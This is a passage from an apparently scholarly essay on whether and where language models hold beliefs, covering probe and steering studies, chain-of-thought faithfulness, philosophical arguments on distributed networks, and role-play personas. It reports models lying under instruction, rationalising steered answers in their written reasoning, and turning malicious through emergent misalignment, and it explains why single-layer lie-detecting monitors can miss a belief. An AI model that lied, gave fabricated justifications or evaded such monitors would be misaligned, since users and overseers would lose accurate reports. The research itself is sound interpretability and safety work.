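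The standard rule for how credences should change is Bayes' rule, which the flight experiment used in a shortened form. In full it is

$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(x)}$$

*P(s)* is the credence in a hypothesis *s* before seeing the evidence *x*, and *P(x | s)* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by *P(x)*, the overall probability of the evidence, makes the new credences add up to one.

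Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats three steps forever: it writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who knows this but starts reading at an arbitrary point should have a credence of 1/3 that each step comes next. Suppose the first digit is 1. The first step never writes a 1, the second always does, and the third does half the time, so the overall probability of a 1 was 1/2. The credence that the digit came from the second step is now

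$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac12} = \frac23$$

and the credence that it was the random digit is 1/3. The process then moves on, so the reader should expect a random digit next with credence 2/3 and the fixed 0 with credence 1/3. The table continues the example.

| Digits read | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
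| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of the four rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the credences and the predictions for later digits differ. After 101, for instance, the reader can be certain that the digit after the next one will be 0.

Researchers call the credences in each row a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as a summary of the text so far that is as useful as that text for predicting the rest. A network that represents such credences has a belief about the process only if it also uses them.

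### Finding a predicted figure in the activations

Credences in three possibilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one possibility and the center for equal credence in all three. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. They calculated the ideal credences in the three states after every possible sequence. Plotted in the triangle, these credences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer saw only the letters, but the theory predicted that training would produce this fractal in its internal representations.

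To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three ideal credences. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. When they instead fitted the map to shuffled credences, each paired with the wrong sequence, it sent all the activations to the center of the triangle, so the fractal came from the activations and not from the fitting.

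The result differed for a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers could not recover these belief states from the final layer or any other single layer, but they could when they joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next bit but do affect later ones. The final layer can discard them because it is used only to predict the next bit.

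These experiments show that the credences can be decoded, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them or how it updates them. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) summarizes related experiments in which small transformers came very close to exact Bayesian inference and their attention weights roughly matched the correct credences. The match is not always exact, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a theory of how attention modifies the ideal updates.

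### From toy sequences to text

Real texts depend on many hidden variables at once. A follow-up study, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), trained transformers on five processes running in parallel. A belief state covering every combination of the processes' hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need two each, or 10 in total. The trained network used about 10 dimensions and kept the five belief states in perpendicular subspaces. Early in training, networks separated the belief states even when the processes were linked and the separation made predictions worse. If large models do the same, researchers might be able to read or change one belief without disturbing the rest.

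Nobody can calculate the ideal credences for ordinary English, because nobody knows all its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding a known variable. A version of Gemma-2 wrote text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear map from the new model's best layer identified the active direction for 57.7% of tokens. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer with access to the steered model would reach 76.2%.

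Much of this success came from recognizing traces of the active direction in the text. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52% on the same documents. It did no worse than the main model before a document's first switch, where knowing about the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the main model combined new evidence with what it had already inferred, as Bayes' rule requires.

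In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied updating in Llama-3.2-1B by giving it a long list of random numbers. The first 1,000 varied around 300 and the rest around 700. After the change, the model's predictions soon centered on 700, but for about 300 tokens they were more spread out than the numbers themselves, which may reflect uncertainty about what kind of list it was.

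The activations for different averages lay along a curve, which made steering harder. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from 300 toward 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point centered on 500 but were far too spread out. The intervention was meant to change only the model's belief about the average, but it also changed its belief about the spread. Moving the activation along the curve largely avoided this.

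### The changing mood of a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after each sentence, rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10. For each emotion, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures farther down and rescues them. The happiness rating fell after the accident, the sadness rating rose when the creatures appeared, and at the end happiness rose and sadness fell.

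To find a simpler space behind the six ratings, the researchers took the 1,000 sentences that scored highest on each emotion and compressed the data into a few dimensions, using standard methods that keep similar points close together. They did this once with the ratings and once with the activations from reading the story without any question. Each story traces a path through both spaces. Emotions that were close in one space were usually close in the other, with a correlation of 0.92 between the distances. The space also resembled one that psychologists derived from people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense different emotions are. For six arbitrary concepts, the correlation was 0.71 and the space had less structure.

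Linear probes on layer 9 activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model produced these activations before it saw any question about emotions, so it apparently assesses a story's mood as it reads.

Steering the model toward one emotion shifted the whole path. Steering toward sadness raised the ratings for sadness and anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering toward one emotion generally had a larger effect on other emotions that were close to it in the space. Steering along a probe's direction at a single layer did little, because later layers corrected for it. Steering seven layers at once worked, as did adding a difference of means at one layer.

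A change of belief should produce some spillover, since a sadder story is usually less happy. But a sadder story need not be angrier, so the effect on anger may only show that the directions overlap. A model could also rate a story 5 either because it is certain the story is moderately sad or because it has no idea whether the story is sad. The path therefore shows how the model's assessment of the story changes, but gives little information about how confident the model is.

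### Two answers in competition

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* examines prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as one stating that the capital of France is New York. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present in its activations during that reasoning.

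They inserted each activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They repeated this at several layers of the second run and counted a mention in any of them. The dominance of an answer *b* is its average score over all the tokens of the reasoning *g* and all *L* layers:

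$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell,\, b)$$

Here *h* is the activation at token *i* and layer ℓ, ψ is its score, and |*g*| is the number of tokens. The researchers used a range of middle-to-upper layers and left out tokens that yielded neither answer. If "Paris" appears for 60% of the activations and "New York" for 20%, Paris leads by 0.4. The table shows the median lead of the correct answer on factual questions, which is negative where the false answer led.

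| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence that mentions the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
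| The same, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave the false answer more weight when it came from a better source, though it influenced Llama much less.

To test whether dominance affects the answer, the researchers added an activation encoding the losing answer at regular intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They also tested sentences with ambiguous pronouns, where the two answers were the people or things a pronoun could refer to. Across both models and both tasks, the intervention moved the gap between the two answers' logits in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. These figures do not measure how often the model changed its answer.

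The measure detects a concept more directly than a belief. A model that reasons "the user says New York, but that is wrong" also represents New York. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned the false answer had a much smaller effect than sentences that asserted it, which helps to rule this out as a full explanation. But a model told to trust the user may accept New York for the sake of the task without believing it, and the dominance score would not distinguish this from belief.

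### When the answer appears in written reasoning

Many models now write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers can compare this text with the activations to see when the model settles on an answer and whether the text reveals it.

On simple questions, a probe can often predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on five models with up to 9 billion parameters, using probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. When the question was whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. On logic problems, where the models benefited most from reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Steering along the probe's direction while the model wrote often changed the answer, and the reasoning sometimes changed to support the new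 answer. One steered model justified a wrong answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may partly have been pushing it toward a particular word.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results for decisions about whether to use a tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalized the change in their written reasoning.

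*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning: using a probe, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed an answer. On harder, graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually, so the text was a better guide to what the model had worked out.

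When a model reconsiders in writing, the change of mind mostly seems genuine. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization in 2.0% of its steps when the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, compared with 4.5% otherwise. It is less clear whether the written reconsideration or the shift in the probe's reading comes first. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the shift, but GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before it, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift.

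Two other studies found that answers emerge late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two Qwen models could not give the answer to school math problems when stopped early in their reasoning, but got closer with each step. In *Why2Speak* (2026), for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe for the model's decision was no better than one that used only the text, with an AUROC below 0.7. It reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations may simply contain what the model has just written.

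A probe may also be detecting what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) used puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considers several candidates in turn. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe on its activations could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation before one name with the activation before another. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but it changed its final answer in only 0.5%.

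The same group found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to decode than the option the model would mention next, even before it had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe therefore tracked the model's view of the question rather than the truth, as a probe for belief should. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results. Even for Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues caution that decoding the answer does not show when the model committed to it.

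### Where the belief is at a given token

The simplest candidate is the activation vector at the current token. It was enough for Mess3 and for the short questions that Cox and colleagues studied, but it often isn't enough in long chains of thought. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes reading a single token were close to chance, while probes that combined activations from many tokens worked. An online post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, reports a similar result for Gemma-3 27B. The model's chains of thought averaged 260 tokens, and single-token probes were near chance until the last 40 tokens.

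The information may stay at earlier tokens until the model needs it, as in the conversations where small talk followed a false statement. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model trained to predict the next token need not have a belief state in the vector it uses to make that prediction.

The vectors at earlier tokens are therefore a better place to look for a belief that the model will need later. But a probe that reads many tokens might combine information that the model itself has never combined. Interrupting the model to ask for its answer is a useful check because the model then has to combine the information itself, though the request may prompt it to compute something it had not already computed.

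The path is a weaker candidate for the belief itself. In the digit example, a reader who has seen 01 and one who has seen 101 should both be certain that a random digit comes next. Their paths differ, but they expect the same of every later digit, so there is no reason to say that they believe different things. The path is still useful evidence, whether researchers trace it in the activations or infer it by sampling many continuations from each point in a text, because a belief should change when the evidence does, and a single activation cannot show whether it would. Sarfati and colleagues could tell that their model was tracking the average only because its predictions changed when the numbers did.

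## A single last state or a distributed process

A belief may build up slowly over a text, but it can affect the next token only through one vector, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. This makes that vector an obvious candidate for the location of a model's current belief. At the other extreme, three philosophers argued in 1990 that some networks spread their information so widely that they contain no separate beliefs.

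### The case for the last state

The argument for the last state has three steps:

1. The text so far affects the next token only through the final vector.
2. What the model believes affects the next token.
3. So the belief is in the final vector.

This argument is a reconstruction. Herrmann and Levinstein accept both premises but do not draw the conclusion. Sarfati and colleagues come closest to drawing it. They write that an internal state drives each prediction and call it an "implicit belief state", but they do not identify this state with the final vector. In their experiment on lists of random numbers, probes could read the average of a list at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last.

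*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an online post about Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, explains that they probed the last token at a late layer because earlier tokens contain no information about the words that follow. This choice of where to measure implied no theory of belief. A commenter recommended a middle layer instead, because late layers seem to deal more with individual tokens.

The conclusion does not follow, because a cause can act through a state without being located in it. Everything a person says depends on the nerves that control the mouth and throat, but nobody thinks the belief about Paris is in those nerves. The premises show only that the final vector must carry the belief's effect on the next token.

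The lying model shows why this matters. When it judges the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", its final vector depends on what it takes to be true, but also on whether the prompt tells it to lie and on whether the answer should be "True", "Yes" or a letter. Different combinations can lead to the same word:

| What the model takes to be true | Instruction | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital | be honest | True |
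| Paris is the capital | lie | False |
| Paris is not the capital | be honest | False |
| Paris is not the capital | lie | True |

An honest model with a true belief and a lying model with a false one both write "True".

The final vectors might still differ when the word is the same, since each contains thousands of numbers, and a defender of the last state could locate the belief in that difference. But a model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the vector has numbers, so, except in special cases, one can calculate the final vector, apart from its length, from the complete list of next-token probabilities. Any trace of the belief in that vector must then also show up in those probabilities, perhaps as a slight difference between words the model was unlikely to write. Saying that the belief is in the final vector is therefore much the same as saying that it is in the output. A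 dispositionalist might accept this, but it gives no reason to look inside the network.

### The same prediction with different weight

Even the complete list of probabilities can leave out part of a belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin except that it landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is

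$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss, but the two beliefs update differently. If the next toss is heads, the first probability rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

To measure weight, the researchers gave models evidence with a share π of heads, followed by *m* new tosses with a share κ of heads. They then estimated how strongly each share affected the prediction:

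$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For example, if the old share has three times as much influence as the share in 16 new tosses, the old evidence counts as much as 48 tosses.

An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists every result or only gives the totals. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters weighted the 64 old tosses like 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and like 9 to 151 when it gave totals. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a model first wrote out the totals in its reasoning, the old tosses counted as 58 to 67 new ones with either kind of prompt.

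Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text. In a steering experiment that supports this, they added a direction to the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models. This gave the models the prediction that a particular record of tosses would have produced, although the text contained no such record. Sixteen new tosses undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length about a library did not.

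In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, the steered belief persisted. Three of every four layers in that model replace attention to earlier tokens with a running state that they update at each token. This is evidence from only one model, but it suggests that the location of a belief may depend on the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, how firmly the model holds a belief seems to depend on earlier tokens, which it can attend to again, as well as on its latest state.

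### Moving to an earlier state

A natural repair is to place the belief in an earlier layer, before the model combines it with the instruction and the answer format. This fits the lying models, in which true and false statements separated well before the lie reversed them. However, an earlier vector is no longer the only route to the output. As Levinstein and Herrmann explain, each layer computes a token's vector from the previous layer's vectors at that token and all earlier ones. For the last token *t*, this means

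$$h_{L,t} = f\big(h_{L-1,1},\, h_{L-1,2},\, \dots,\, h_{L-1,t}\big)$$

In a text of 500 tokens, everything that affects the next token passes through one vector after the last layer, but through as many as 500 vectors one layer earlier. The argument that a belief must be in a particular vector because it has no other way to reach the output therefore works only for the vector after the last layer. Researchers may still find a belief in an earlier vector, but they need evidence from probes and interventions to show that it is there.

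The last state is also a poor place to keep a belief for later use. No later layer reads it, so it affects later tokens only through the token the model chooses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. Anything else the model uses to write its next sentence must come from earlier layers. Sarfati and colleagues' results are consistent with a loss of information at the end. They measured the number of dimensions needed to describe how their probes read the average, and this number grew through the layers and then dropped at the last one.

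The flight recommendation model gives more direct evidence that late states encode a choice more than a belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to decode the probability of recommending each flight from the activation just before the answer. The decoded probabilities began to favor particular flights at around layer 15, and by the last layer the most probable flight matched the ideal assistant's top choice 87% of the time. When the decoded probabilities were closer to the ideal assistant's, the model's actual probabilities were too. The accuracy of the decoded beliefs about the user had no such relationship to the model's behavior. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this does not make the beliefs irrelevant, since a model can have the right belief and still have to choose among three almost equally good flights.

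The edit to the belief covered many tokens and layers because an edit at a single token and layer had no effect on the model's recommendations. A stronger edit at a single token and layer might have worked, but this result gives little support to the idea that one earlier vector carries the whole belief.

### Whether distributed networks have separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, set a demanding standard for having beliefs. They say that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, treats beliefs as functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose a single belief), semantically interpretable (each belief has a particular content) and causally active (beliefs produce other beliefs and actions). They call this combination *propositional modularity*.

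For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. In folk psychology, there is normally a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and one belief can be active while the other plays no part.

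Ramsey and colleagues built a small network for which they thought such questions made no sense. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as 16 binary digits ("Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111) and trained the network to classify 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new propositions correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

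No part of this network stores "Dogs have fur" by itself. Every judgment uses many of the same weights, and each weight helps encode many propositions. The researchers then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers saw no shared feature of their weights and units that could count as the belief.

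From this they concluded that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. They did not claim that human memory works this way. The argument also applies only if the network is a theory of the mind itself. If the network merely describes the hardware, that hardware could be running a system with discrete beliefs, much as a computer can scatter a sentence across its memory and still delete only that sentence.

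Language models are much larger networks that also spread information across many weights, so the argument threatens the idea that they have beliefs. But Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely, and interpretability researchers now have tools to look for one.

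### Discrete directions and shared causes

One reply is that information can be discrete in activation space even when it is spread over the weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it, and is most strongly active only when the bridge is present. When researchers fixed the direction's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

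This direction is interpretable and causally active, and researchers can change it separately from others, so it largely meets the three demands. However, it represents a concept, not a belief. Some beliefs also vary too smoothly for each to have its own direction. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes trained to distinguish two nearby averages performed worse the farther the tested averages were from those two, because the activations lay along a curve.

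Ramsey and colleagues had considered an early version of this reply. Critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network processed that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, but people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. Chalmers's distinction between occurrent beliefs in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights answers part of this objection, because a standing belief could be a disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but thought they were too entangled to play separate causal roles. In their network, nobody could say that the disposition about the hotel had produced a conclusion while the one about the train had not.

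*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers a way to test for separate causal roles, based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. For Davies, tacit knowledge of a rule takes more than behaving as if one followed it, but the rule doesn't have to be written down inside. Related answers must have a common cause. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. Changing one internal process should affect only one answer if the model has memorized each question separately, but all of them if they depend on that process.

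Davies argued that distributed networks could not meet this requirement. The same word produces different patterns in different contexts, as "coffee" does in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing would reliably trigger the same process. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. Transformers give related inputs nearby vectors, which can trigger the same process without being identical.

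Budding's main evidence that some models meet the requirement is that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings. But some edits worked on "toothache" and not on "tooth pain", which weakens this evidence, and an edit can also succeed at a layer that does not store the fact. Still, ROME changed one fact with only a small effect on similar subjects. This is closer to Henry forgetting about his keys than Ramsey and colleagues' networks would suggest. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in a fuller sense, so even a clear positive result would not settle whether the model has beliefs.

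### Whether belief requires discreteness

Another reply is that beliefs need not be discrete. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes the argument by Ramsey and colleagues as the most widely debated argument from networks of this kind to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist. It identifies propositional modularity, which treats beliefs as discrete internal states, as central to that argument. Some critics deny that everyday talk about belief makes any such assumption about the mind's inner workings, and dispositionalists and interpretationists can do without it.

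The dispute is partly about how wrong a theory can be while still describing something real. Ptolemy's theory of the planets was badly wrong, but the planets existed. Ramsey and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of the ordinary theory of belief and still say that beliefs exist. They object that the same reasoning would show that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They admit that they have no general rule for such cases and that these are judgment calls.

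In the earlier example of a model that rejects a job applicant and gives a respectable reason, researchers want to find out whether it acted on a belief about her qualifications or one about her race. As with Clouseau, they need to know which of two beliefs was active. A system might have beliefs even if this question had no answer, but the question would then be useless for auditing the system's decisions. Beliefs therefore don't seem to have to be discrete, though some of the explanations that make them worth finding seem to require it.

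### Piecemeal tracking and parallel mechanisms

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a middle position, piecemeal truth-tracking, in which a model has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They expect real models to fall between the extreme where a single direction at one layer marks truth for every sentence and the extreme where no direction does so consistently even within a narrow subject.

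Herrmann and Levinstein's test of uniformity differs from the three demands of Ramsey and colleagues. A model could have one discrete state for beliefs about cities and a different one for beliefs about numbers. Each state might meet all three demands even though the model as a whole failed the uniformity test. Conversely, a uniform truth direction would not show that the stored facts behind its readings were separate from one another.

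The coin experiments are an example of piecemeal tracking. Li and colleagues tested the model on the same coin in two ways, by measuring the probability it gave to heads as the next result in the sequence and by asking it how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. An ideal observer would base both answers on one belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses by 10 percentage points raised the probability of heads on the next toss by 7.4 points. Stating a probability of heads in the prompt had almost no effect on the next-toss probability.

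The explicit estimates showed the opposite pattern. In the three smallest models, they mostly followed probabilities stated in the prompt and responded much less to the listed tosses. Qwen3-8B's estimate followed the list closely once the model had counted the heads in writing. Before the count, the information was already available but affected only one kind of answer. There may therefore be no single answer to what the model believes about the coin before it counts.

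Beckmann and Queloz propose that a model's more advanced mechanisms operate alongside simpler ones instead of replacing them. The simpler mechanisms include repeating memorized text, using statistics about short word sequences and relying on rough rules of thumb. More advanced ones connect concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, or apply a general principle that links many facts. Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanisms handle a given task instead of how advanced language models are in general.

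Their subject is understanding, but the idea also applies to belief. A model could write "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because the phrase is so common, because it has retrieved a fact about France, or both. The common phrase would explain that answer but not advice about where to find the French parliament. If the retrieved fact guides a range of behavior and the common phrase does not, the fact is a better candidate for the belief, even if the phrase alone would have been enough to produce "Paris".

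Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for separate routes by restricting which tokens the flight model could attend to. One restriction made it pass an updated belief from round to round. The other let it gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. Its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 56% with the first restriction and to 68% with the second. The model may normally use both routes but rely more on gathering the evidence at once. The restrictions also forced it to work in a way it had not learned, so the drops in agreement may exaggerate how much it depends on the blocked connections.

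### What the views predict

Few of these authors say what their view implies for current experiments, but the views lead one to expect different results:

| View | Removing a state | Editing a state | A monitor that reads one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief is the last state | All influence of the text on the next token disappears | The next word changes, but later text changes only because of that word | It works at the last layer |
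| The belief is one earlier state | The model loses that belief and keeps the others | All answers that depend on the belief change | It works at the right layer and token |
| There are no discrete beliefs | Many judgments get worse together | Changing one belief disturbs unrelated ones | It may predict an answer but cannot identify the belief behind it |
| Truth-tracking is piecemeal | Only some subjects or kinds of question suffer | The change carries over to some uses but not others | It works on cases like those in its training |
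| Mechanisms work in parallel | Little changes if another mechanism gives the same answer | The old answer returns in some contexts | It misses answers that come from other mechanisms |

Ablating the last state is uninformative because it would disrupt any answer, whatever the model believed. In earlier layers, a small effect is ambiguous because other components may compensate for the loss, but a large and specific effect is more informative. Removing the belief router that Steele and colleagues found had such an effect. This suggests a discrete state, although the router selects a point of view and does not carry a belief's content.

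Editing distinguishes the views better if researchers also check what the model writes after its first answer. Changing only the final vector could make a model write "Rome" as the capital of France without changing anything else it computed about France. If it then recommended museums in Paris, the edit would have changed only the word it wrote, not its belief. The mixed results of weight edits fit piecemeal tracking or parallel mechanisms better than a single state, because edits often change the model's answer to one phrasing of a question but not to another. The results also count against the most extreme distributed view, since many edits do little damage to similar facts.

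A monitor at the last layer would be a bad lie detector because it could read little more than the probabilities of the next word, which favor the lie when the model is lying. A middle layer is more promising, but as the flight model suggests, a monitor of one layer could read a belief that no longer affects the answer from that layer, or miss part of a belief that is spread over many tokens and layers. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* averages its measure over many tokens and layers, so it depends less on any one location. However, an average can hide a brief but decisive state, or a disagreement between two mechanisms.

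Even a perfect reading of the model's current answer would not show how much new evidence would change it. Li and colleagues compared lists of tosses with totals that produced the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In five of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far with one format as with the other. A monitor meant to predict a model's behavior after it receives new evidence would have to track how the readings change as that evidence comes in.

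## Whose belief it is: the model, one conversation or a character

A language model normally answers that the Earth orbits the Sun, but when it plays Aristotle it says that the Sun orbits the Earth. Even if researchers found the internal state behind each answer, they would still have to decide who holds the belief. One candidate is the trained model, a network with fixed weights that thousands of conversations can use at once. Another is an instance, the model running on a single conversation. A third is a persona, the character in whose voice the model writes, such as Aristotle or the helpful assistant that chatbots play by default.

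Some beliefs seem easy to attribute. The weights make the fact about Paris available in every conversation, so that belief is naturally the model's. If a user mentions that her company has moved to Lyon, only the instance in that conversation has the information. The Aristotle case is harder because the same weights, and even the same conversation, can produce both claims about the Sun.

### Truth readings during role-play

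Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it writes. They used 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each one, they compared 120 false statements the character would have believed with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both claims are false, a truth probe should give them similar scores unless the character's opinions affect its output.

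The researchers induced the characters by describing them in the prompt, by listing biographical facts without a name, or by fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. They also used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer in-character answers and then trains it on its own descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they used bad medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it malicious in unrelated conversations too.

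The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The readings come from probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Training | Change in truth reading | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
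| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern falsehoods the character would have believed. For the misaligned model, the reading covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. The other two columns cover a wider range of false claims. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the readings rose by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

After fine-tuning on answers in character, Llama identified itself as the character 98% of the time, so a failure to adopt the role does not explain the small change in the first row. But it easily gave up the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues describe an exchange in which a model fine-tuned to answer as Darwin asserted that the aether exists. When the user said that many experts disagreed, the model replied, still as Darwin, that it was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

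The character's opinions had some effect on the readings. With every method, the falsehoods the character would have believed moved toward "true" relative to the matched falsehoods. But a separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95% accuracy, using a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to have separate representations of what people of an era believed and what is true.

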